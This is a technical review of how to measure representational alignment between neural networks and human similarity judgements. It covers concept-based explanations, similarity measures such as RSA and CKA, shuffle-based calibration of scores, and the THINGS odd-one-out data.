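# Representational alignment between neural networks and humans, and whether concept-based explanations make latent spaces trustworthy

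## What has to be shown before a latent space is trusted

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many steps of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs come out right. The finished network may work very well, but a reader cannot tell from its millions of constants why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers have tried to make this clearer by comparing the inside of a network with the way people sort and describe the world. Some measure whether pictures that people find alike also lie close together inside the network. Others search the network for properties that people have words for, and explain its answers in those words. Both kinds of work help address when someone who must rely on a model has good reason to trust what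 goes on inside it.

### From a photograph to a point in space

A network that labels a photograph "zebra" receives the photograph as a grid of pixel values and processes it in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. The last layer produces a score for every label on the network's list, and the network chooses the label with the highest score.

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. If the list has 512 numbers, it fixes a point in a 512-dimensional space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. This space is the layer's latent space. Every photograph has a point in it, and if the layers form a simple chain, the later layers compute their output from that point alone. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits the model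 f at the chosen layer and writes it as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the photograph x into its activation vector and g turns that vector into scores.

A concept is a property or category that people can name and recognise, such as "striped". Kůr and colleagues treat it as a function that gives every input a number from 0 to 1. For "striped", a zebra gets 1, a grey horse gets 0 and a faintly marked foal gets something in between. This definition is too broad on its own, since "the 4,017th pixel is brighter than average" also gives every photograph a number. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds the condition that a human defines what the concept means. The choice of human also matters, because "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and gibberish to the patient, an example from *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023).

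A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's output in terms of concepts, such as stripes. An older method, the saliency map, is a heat map of the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. On the zebra photograph, it might highlight the animal's flank. The viewer can't tell from this whether the stripes, the horse-like body or the contrast of black and white mattered, and so can't tell what the network would do with a different picture. An explanation that the network relied on the stripes would resolve this ambiguity, if true.

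### Alignment of representations and alignment of values

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information processing systems agree. Here the two systems are a network and people. Measuring alignment involves five choices: which items to show, which systems to compare, what to record from each, how to make the recordings comparable, and which function to score them with. For the zebra network, these might be a thousand photographs, one network and a group of volunteers, the activation vectors of one layer and the volunteers' similarity judgements, a table of pairwise differences for each side, and a correlation between the two tables. The score can depend heavily on the photographs and the function, so it is hard to interpret unless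 these choices are reported with it.

In AI research, "alignment" more often refers to values, meaning that models act in keeping with what people want and consider right. A model can have representational alignment without value alignment, and vice versa. For example, a language model might represent honesty much as people do, close to frankness and far from fraud, and still produce lies. Representational alignment also differs from agreement in outputs. Two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps, and two systems with similar early representations can diverge later on. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. They still consider the link worth studying, because what a system represents constrains what it will learn to output.

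### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who calls a latent space "human-like" or "interpretable" may mean any of four things.

1. The space orders things as people do. Zebras lie near horses and far from kettles.
2. A concept can be read from the space. Given only the activation vector, a simple classifier can tell whether the photograph shows stripes. In the notation above, there is a function e for which e(h(x)) comes close to c(x).
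3. The model uses the concept for its output. Take the stripes out of the activation vector, leave the rest alone, and the zebra score drops.
4. The explanation lets a person predict or correct the model. Someone who learns that the network relies on stripes foresees trouble with a horse in a striped blanket, and knows which photographs to add to the training set.

The evidence for one of these is often presented as if it covered the next.

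A network can match human similarity judgements without encoding anything about stripes. To place zebras nearer to horses than to kettles, it only has to separate animals from household goods. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with between 2 and 64 broad classes and trained hundreds of networks on these classes alone. They compared the networks with about 4.7 million judgements in which some 12,000 people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the human judgements better than every other model in the comparison, including large and widely used ones. Eight classes provide at most three bits of label information per picture, too little to specify a category as fine as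 "zebra". The best score in the comparison evidently does not require training on fine distinctions, though stripes may still be readable in these networks, since a network can retain details that its labels leave out.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, controlled experiment in which a network learned to detect two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on new data. In its second-to-last layer, the simple property accounted for more than half of the variance (the total spread of the activation vectors) and the complicated one for about 5%. A standard comparison of geometry rated this network as very similar to one that had learned only the simple property. If "animal" is the simple property and "striped" the complicated one, the similarity score would hardly change if the network stopped representing "striped".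 The experiment also shows that a concept can be perfectly readable and still barely affect the overall geometry.

Reading a concept from a latent space does not show that the model uses it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed models pairs of ordinary and edited photographs, such as a normal ostrich and one with three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. Over 197 pairs, one small model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. When it gave the familiar number instead of the true one, a classifier reading its middle layers still put more than 50% probability on the true count in about half of the cases. For a larger model of the same family, the classifier did so in 62.5% of such cases.

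To find out which layers affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the smaller model on the ordinary picture and swapped in, one layer at a time, the internal state produced by the edited picture. The swap hardly changed the answer in the middle layers, but its effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. The count was therefore available well before it had much influence on the answer. Similarly, if a zebra's stripes were painted out, the middle layers could represent a plain coat while the model still answered "zebra".

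This is apparently not a rare accident. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two vision-language models about the colour, material and shape of objects in more than 6,000 images and examined the wrong answers. They estimate that in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's, the model had encoded the evidence for the right answer and failed to use it. Their classifier can itself be mistaken, so they also derived a lower bound. They obscured the object in each picture and counted how often the classifier then found no evidence. With both rates taken over the model's errors,

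share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (rate of "no evidence" on the original pictures) / (rate of "no evidence" on the obscured pictures).

The bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, assuming that the classifier reports "no evidence" at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does on the obscured pictures. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to newer ones. But the mistake these results expose, assuming that a model uses whatever information it encodes, does not depend on the model's size.

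The best-known case of a model using a concept is the zebra. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represented "striped" as a direction in latent space and found that, of the textures tested, it mattered most to the zebra label. *FastCAV* (2025), which tests a faster way to find such directions, also reports that "striped" influences that label. But such a finding is useful only if the explanation conveys it to people. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to learn whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. When they showed 50 people saliency maps and asked which had mattered more, the answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were very confident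 about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment did not test whether statements about concepts would have served them better.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The people in that experiment were confident but did no better than chance, which is why researchers judge explanations by two separate standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "It's a zebra because of the stripes" is very plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network is responding to dry grass in the background. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived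 at it.

Nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human labels do not help either, because they record what the model should have relied on, and an explanation must also be accurate when the model is wrong.

An explanation can help people predict a model's errors even when the concept it names plays no part in the output, so success with users does not show that the model uses the concept. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

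Full faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and kinds of input. "Because of the stripes" could explain the network's behaviour well on close-ups and poorly on distant herds. The degree is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It considers faithfulness a validation problem that is still open.

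### Two routes to trust

One way to build trust in a latent space is to compare its overall geometry with human judgements. This does not require a list of concepts in advance, because volunteers can pick the odd one out of three pictures without naming a reason. The result is a single number that can be compared across many models. However, the number does not show which distinctions produced it, and Lampinen and colleagues' experiment shows that a few simple ones can dominate.

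The other route is to look for named concepts inside the space. An evaluator may choose the concepts beforehand, build them into the model as a required intermediate step, or let an algorithm propose directions and name them afterwards. This gives answers a person can use, such as that both "striped" and "savannah" are present, but it also makes it easier to fool oneself. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different sets of directions reproduce the same activation vectors equally well, and that small changes in a discovery algorithm's settings can yield a very different set. They check discovered directions against human-labelled concepts, and treat a match only as a sign of plausibility.

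An evaluator would begin with the easiest and most general test, then move to harder and more specific ones. The evaluator would first score how closely the geometry of the latent space matches that of human representations, and find out what behaviour that score predicts. The next step would be to look for the concepts that matter to the task, change them inside the model and observe the effect on its output. Finally, the evaluator would give the explanation to the people who will work with the model and count how many of the model's faults they catch. The later tests are worth running even if the first score is poor, because a network whose overall geometry is very different from ours may still use "striped" exactly as its explanation describes.

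## Scoring the similarity of two representations

Showing two systems the same n items, say 1,000 photographs, produces two tables of numbers, X and Y, with one row per photograph. The number of columns, d, is the width of the layer and may differ between the tables. Column 5 of X does not correspond to column 5 of Y, so subtracting one table from the other would be meaningless. A similarity measure has to either compare relations among the photographs or first find the best alignment between the two spaces.

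### Representational similarity analysis by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, checks whether two systems keep the same pairs of items apart. From people it needs only judgements of how different two things are, so it suits comparisons between a network and human volunteers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the usual procedure:

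1. For each system, build a dissimilarity matrix, a table that holds the dissimilarity of every pair of items. For a network, a common choice is one minus the correlation between the two activation vectors.
2. Take each pair once, which leaves m = n(n − 1)/2 values per system.
3. Rank the values within each system, from the most similar pair to the least similar.
4. Correlate the two lists of ranks. This is the Spearman correlation. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(m(m² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

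Four items give six pairs, few enough to do on paper:

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Human rank | Model dissimilarity | Model rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| cat–car | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 9 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 10 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the score is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 0.77. The score depends only on the order of the values within each set, so it doesn't matter that the people used a scale up to 10 and the model's values stay below 1.

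Most of the seemingly good score of 0.77 comes from distinguishing animals from vehicles. A model that could make only that distinction would give cat–dog and car–truck the two lowest dissimilarities, order everything else at random, and score 0.69 on average.

### Four other measures and what they ignore

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also works from pairs of items, but it uses the size of each relation and not just its rank. The evaluator first subtracts each column's average, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to zero. Then, for each pair of items i and j, the evaluator multiplies the two activation vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This inner product, Kᵢⱼ, is large when both items lie far from the average in the same direction. If L is the corresponding table for the other system, then

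CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where the sums run over all i and j, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the items. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The simplest score is the mean of the resulting correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. A popular variant, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation.

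The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating and reflecting one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure how far the table stretches space along each of its main directions. Researchers usually first centre both tables and scale them to the same overall size.

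Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the simplest of the five. For every item it lists the k closest items in each space and takes the share that appears on both lists:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If k is 10 and four photographs are among the zebra's ten nearest in both spaces, the zebra contributes 0.4 to the average.

Each measure ignores certain differences between two spaces:

| Measure | Changes to a space that leave the score as it was |
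|---|---|
| RSA | Anything that preserves the order of the dissimilarities |
| Linear CKA | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, scaling everything equally |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, including stretching some directions and squashing others |
| Procrustes, after centring and scaling | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, scaling everything equally |
| mKNN | Anything that preserves each item's k nearest neighbours |

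Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences matter. Suppose two networks have the same main directions in their latent spaces, including one for "striped", but the photographs spread out along these directions by amounts aᵢ in one network and bᵢ in the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) worked out how three measures treat this case in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. The CCA distance is zero as long as none of the spreads is zero. The squared Procrustes distance is the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)². CKA depends on the products aᵢ²bᵢ², so the widest directions dominate it. For example, if the spreads are 10 and 3 in one network and 10 and 0 in the other, CKA is 0.996, although the second network has no variance along a direction that holds 8% of the variance in the first.

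Ding and colleagues also tested the measures on BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted the directions of its last layer one by one, starting with those of least variance, until each measure showed a larger difference than it does between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the directions were deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes reached the threshold at about 85% and projection-weighted CCA at about 55%. But projection-weighted CCA was too sensitive to the random starting point. It rated layer 7 of one copy as further from layer 7 of the other copy than from any other layer of its own network. Procrustes was the most consistent across their benchmarks, though not by much. The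 models are old, but CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions follows from its formula and applies to any network.

### How unrelated representations get high scores

A similarity score also needs to be compared with a null baseline, which is the score the measure gives when the two representations have no real relation. For CKA, this baseline can be very far from zero.

Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and both tables have d columns. The two tables then have nothing to do with each other. Still, each column of X will correlate slightly with each column of Y by accident, and CKA squares these accidents, so they add up when they might have cancelled out. Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared size of XᵀY/(n − 1) averages d²/(n − 1). The matching term in the denominator, which compares each table with itself, comes to about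 d + d²/n. Dividing the one by the other gives

baseline of CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

With n = 1,000 photographs, the baseline is 0.43 for layers of width 768 and 0.80 for layers of width 4,096, both common widths. A wide network can therefore appear better aligned than a narrow one just because it is wider. With 50,000 photographs, the baseline for the wider layers would fall to 0.08.

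The inflation persists even when the two systems have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share a fixed fraction of their variance. If they share half, the true CKA is 0.25, but for any fixed number of items the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

Debiased CKA corrects ordinary CKA by leaving out each item's inner product with itself and adjusting for the finite number of items. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that ordinary CKA barely changes when the data are shuffled so that the rows no longer correspond, whereas debiased CKA does change. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a representation, or breaking the correspondence, even raised ordinary CKA. However,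 according to Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, debiased CKA can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations if the data cover only a sample of the stimuli and a sample of the neurons. This mostly concerns brain recordings, since a researcher with access to a network can read all of its units.

The baseline of Procrustes similarity grows with width, much like that of CKA, while the baseline of RSA stays near zero at any width. For nearest neighbours, the baseline is exactly k/(n − 1) on average, because two random lists of k items, drawn from the n − 1 available, share an average of k²/(n − 1) items, and dividing by k gives the score. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the baseline is about 0.01.

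Searching for the best layer inflates any of these scores further. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer networks give 576 comparisons, and the highest of 576 chance scores lies well above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that the excess can grow in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, but it raises scores more for deeper networks, which also tend to be wider.

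### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure and needs no formula for the baseline. They estimate the baseline by deliberately destroying the relation between the two systems and then computing the measure.

1. Compute the score exactly as it will appear in the results. If that is the maximum over all layer pairs, compute the maximum.
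2. Shuffle the rows of one system, so that the activation vector of the zebra photograph now stands opposite a kettle. Use the same shuffle for all of that system's layers.
3. Compute the score again in full, including the search for the best layer pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the value 95% of the way up. This is the threshold τ.
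6. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ. Perfect similarity still gives 1.
7. Report the p-value as well: the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real data, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

Suppose two pairs of networks, one narrow and one wide, both have a raw CKA of 0.85. If the threshold is 0.43 for the narrow pair and 0.80 for the wide pair, their calibrated scores are 0.74 and 0.25.

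Step 3 is easy to get wrong. An evaluator who calibrates each layer pair separately and then picks the highest result reintroduces the inflation. The method also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the set contains ten photographs of each animal, or successive frames of a video, the shuffles have to account for that grouping. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles took only 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for nearest neighbours.

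The example with cats and trucks is small enough to check every possible shuffle. There are 24 ways to assign the model's four rows to the four names, and three of them, including the correct one, score at least 0.77. The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of similarity. One wrong assignment scores 0.94 by swapping cat with truck and dog with car. RSA's baseline is near zero on average, but with only four items a single score can be far from zero by chance.

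### Do networks converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Much of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with capability. But capable networks also tend to be wide and deep, which can raise the scores too, so the hypothesis was an obvious one to retest with calibrated scores.

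Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They paired 12 language models, given the captions, with 17 vision models, given the pictures, and used the best layer pair for each. Then they correlated the scores with the language model's capability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, and from 0.65 to −0.01 for debiased CKA. The correlation barely changed for nearest-neighbour overlap, from 0.85 to 0.84. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models still agreed more than expected by chance on both kinds of measure. So the similarity between these models' representations of pictures and text is real, but the evidence that their overall geometry grows more alike with capability is much weaker than it seemed.

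Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Two replies challenge this on different grounds. The first, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), points out that the comparison changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each space by the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that the two spaces share. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs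 was 0.97. A further test gave credit for a shared neighbour or link only to the extent that the two spaces also agreed on the distance between the two items. At a moderately strict setting, both measures kept less than 6% of their original score. On this evidence, the spaces converge on which items belong together, at both small and large scales.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few to reveal fine structure. In such a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. They compared a vision model with a language model while enlarging the collection from which they drew neighbours. With the number of neighbours fixed at 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in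 the enlarged collections, so the measure could still detect similarity there. When the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models apparently form similar broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

This second objection seems more serious. It also applies to the spanning-tree result, because You and colleagues used the same kind of small collection, with 1,024 pictures. This matters when judging a single model because a picture's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection, so an overlap of 0.135 on a thousand assorted pictures is no evidence that the network groups zebras by their stripes.

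### Outliers, shared weights and misleadingly low scores

Even a score calibrated for chance can mislead if a few items dominate it. If a photograph lies 100 times as far from the centre as the others, its inner product with itself is 10,000 times as large, and the sums in the CKA formula square that again. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, note that a few extreme outliers can make two perfectly aligned representations look unrelated. They suggest using a triplet index instead, which is the share of all triplets for which both spaces agree on whether A is closer to B than to C. Unrelated spaces score about one half, whatever their width. Each item has a limited influence, so 10 outliers among 1,000 items can move the score by at most 0.03.

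Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, are a more troubling case. Usually, one component turns the picture into a series of vectors, called visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the vectors for the words. Researchers often measure how similar the two streams are inside the language model, and take high similarity as a sign that the model has integrated the picture with the text. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) tested this interpretation on 13 models by replacing every visual token with random noise of the same length, which removed all information about the picture. Accuracy on questions about the pictures fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the similarity scores did not fall, and many rose. The median CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.20, and the median cosine of the smallest angle between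 the main directions of the two streams rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

The cause lies in the weights, which are fixed by training. Both streams pass through the same layers, and one step in each layer amplifies some output directions more than others. The outputs therefore lean towards those directions, whether the input is text, a picture or noise. When Wang and colleagues bypassed the part of each layer that contains this step, the cosine changed about 3.5 times as much as when they bypassed the attention mechanism, the other main part. Shuffling would not expose the problem with the cosine, because the main directions of a set of tokens don't depend on the tokens' order.

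Wang and colleagues found a better indicator, the gap between the largest and second-largest cosine. The two streams overlap along many directions with real pictures but along only one with noise, and the gap was wider with noise in all 13 models. But the gap tracks whether the input has the structure of a picture, not whether the picture is useful. When they supplied a real picture from a different question, the gap was between those of the other two cases, while median accuracy was 36%, slightly lower than the 39% with noise. Their experiment compares two streams within one model, so it does not show that scores against human judgements have the same flaw, but it does show that researchers can test whether a score depends on content by removing the content and measuring again.

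Low scores can also mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that together encode a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the four preferences are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferences by the same angle φ doesn't change what the neurons encode, since a simple linear readout can recover the direction perfectly either way. But the similarity between the responses to north and to east is sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and one half when φ is 45 degrees. Comparing the similarity tables of the original and rotated neurons would therefore suggest that they represent the circle differently, although they are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike.

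### What to report with a score

Similarity scores depend on the items used to compute them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of images and found that two models could be similar on one collection and much less similar on another. Pairs with intermediate scores varied the most. A score from a single collection therefore describes the models only on that collection, and an evaluator who wants to draw a broader conclusion should repeat the measurement on images like those the model will be used on.

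A reader also needs to know what a good score would have been. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on a standard set of photographs with long captions, and used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of that ceiling by CKA, but 51 to 58% by RSA. Someone who saw only the CKA result would think the two kinds of model nearly interchangeable. When models are compared with people, the ceiling depends on how much the volunteers agree with one another.

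Along with a similarity score, an evaluator should report:

- the exact measure, including the dissimilarity used for RSA, the value of k for nearest neighbours, and whether CKA is debiased
- the number of items, where they come from and how alike they are
- the widths of the layers, and how many layer pairs the evaluator searched
- the threshold from shuffling, the calibrated score and the p-value
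- a second measure that ignores different things, such as nearest neighbours next to CKA
- the score after replacing the content with noise, and the score that two good systems of the same kind reach

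## Comparing a model with human similarity judgements

An evaluator can read a network's activation vectors directly but has to infer people's representations from their behaviour. The usual method is to ask people how similar things are, then check how well similarities in the latent space match their judgements. The resulting alignment score depends on how the evaluator asks, who answers, and whether the evaluator adjusts the latent space before comparing it.

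### Three ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask volunteers to rate the similarity of two pictures on a scale, say from 1 to 9. The number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of 360 photographs of rocks, which make 64,620 pairs, most of them rated only once or twice. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

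An arrangement task collects many comparisons at once. Volunteers move pictures on a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar the pictures seem, so placing 20 pictures yields 190 distances. A flat screen can't show every similarity, since a zebra may belong near a horse for its shape and near a striped blanket for its pattern. Repeating the task with different selections of pictures helps. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants repeatedly arranged objects in a circular arena until their arrangements reached a set level of consistency.

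In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one that least belongs. Someone who picks the car from a cat, a dog and a car implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. Some triplets are harder than others. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) contrast the easy "cat, dog, candelabra" with the harder "knife, table, candelabra". The task doesn't require people to interpret a scale, but a choice among three options carries very little information, so researchers need a huge number of choices.

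### The THINGS judgements and their noise ceiling

The standard collection of human similarity judgements is THINGS, described in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). It contains 4.70 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects. Those objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so the choices cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets.

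To fill in the rest, Hebart and colleagues fitted a list of numbers to each object, so that objects people tended to keep together got similar lists. They allowed no negative numbers and pushed most towards zero. The fit produced 66 numbers, or dimensions, per object. The two constraints let people recognise what the dimensions stand for, such as "plant-related", "green" or "dessert". An earlier fit to 1.46 million choices produced only 49 dimensions and merged some properties that the larger fit separates, such as being green and being a plant. The 66 dimensions give a similarity for every pair of objects, including pairs that nobody saw together, so researchers can also use RSA to compare these similarities with a network's.

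The 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of the choices not used to fit them. This is close to the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach, which is below 100% because people disagree. If 20 of 30 people pick the car, 7 the dog and 3 the cat, the best possible prediction is "car", and it is wrong for a third of them. To estimate the ceiling, researchers have about 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets, predict each person's choice from the majority of the others, and average the results. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, put it at 67.8%. Hebart and colleagues obtained 68.7% and 67.7% from two sets of repeated triplets.

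Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, so the useful range is 33.3% to about 68%. A model with 50% accuracy covers about half of that range, and the 66 dimensions cover about nine tenths.

### From similarities to choices

A model supplies similarities, while people supply choices that vary from person to person. To connect the two, researchers use a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into probabilities. If S(b,c) is the similarity of items b and c, that pair gets the weight w(b,c) = e^(S(b,c)/T), and

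P(a is the odd one out) = w(b,c) / [w(b,c) + w(a,c) + w(a,b)].

An item is likely to be the odd one out if the other two are similar. The temperature T sets how strictly the choices follow the similarities.

Suppose the similarity is 2 for cat and dog, and 0 for both cat and car and dog and car. At temperature 1, the probability of choosing the car is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39/9.39 = 0.79, and the cat and the dog get about 0.11 each. At temperature 0.5 the car's probability rises to 0.96, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.58. The car remains the most likely choice at every temperature, so temperature has no effect on accuracy if the evaluator only takes the model's top choice. But it matters a great deal for simulating human answers.

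### Comparing directly or after fitting

The evaluator can compute similarities from the latent space without transforming it first. Muttenthaler and colleagues use cosine similarity, the inner product of two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and count how often the model's odd one out matches the human choice.

The alternative is to fit a linear map first. The evaluator multiplies every activation vector by a table of weights, W, and chooses the weights that make the human choices as probable as possible:

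minimise −(1/n) Σ log P(human choice) + λ × penalty(W),

where the sum runs over n triplets and the penalty discourages extreme weights. The evaluator then tests the result on objects that played no part in the fitting. This is a linear probe whose target is human judgement.

The argument for fitting is that a network may represent the same properties as people but give them different emphasis. Imagine a latent space with two dimensions. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for other things, and the second is 2 for black things and −2 for white ones. A black cat is then (1, 2), a white dog (1, −2) and a black car (−1, 2). A fitted map could shrink the second dimension to a quarter of its size:

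| Pair | Inner product before fitting | Inner product after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat, white dog | −3 | 0.75 |
| Black cat, black car | 3 | −0.75 |
| White dog, black car | −5 | −1.25 |

Before fitting, the network already represents the relevant distinction but gives colour too much weight, so the dog is the odd one out. After fitting, the odd one out is the car, which most people would probably choose.

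But a real map has far more freedom than this one. For a layer 2,048 units wide, W has about 4.2 million weights, almost as many as there are choices in THINGS. A fitted comparison therefore tests whether a linear map can extract a human-like order from the space, while a direct comparison tests whether the space already has that order.

### What has made models more human-like

Muttenthaler and colleagues made both comparisons for a wide range of vision models, using the 1.46 million choices available at the time. They found almost no relation between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its direct agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). Neither the architecture nor the number of parameters made much difference. But networks with the same architecture differed substantially in their agreement with people when they had different training objectives, meaning the quantities that training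 is meant to improve.

Training data also affected agreement. After fitting, models trained on captioned pictures or on very large picture collections agreed with people best, at 60 to 61.5%. The fitted maps also improved agreement with two separate sets of arrangement data, so their benefit was not limited to one task. The models matched people well on animals and food, but less well on triplets that depended on sport or royalty.

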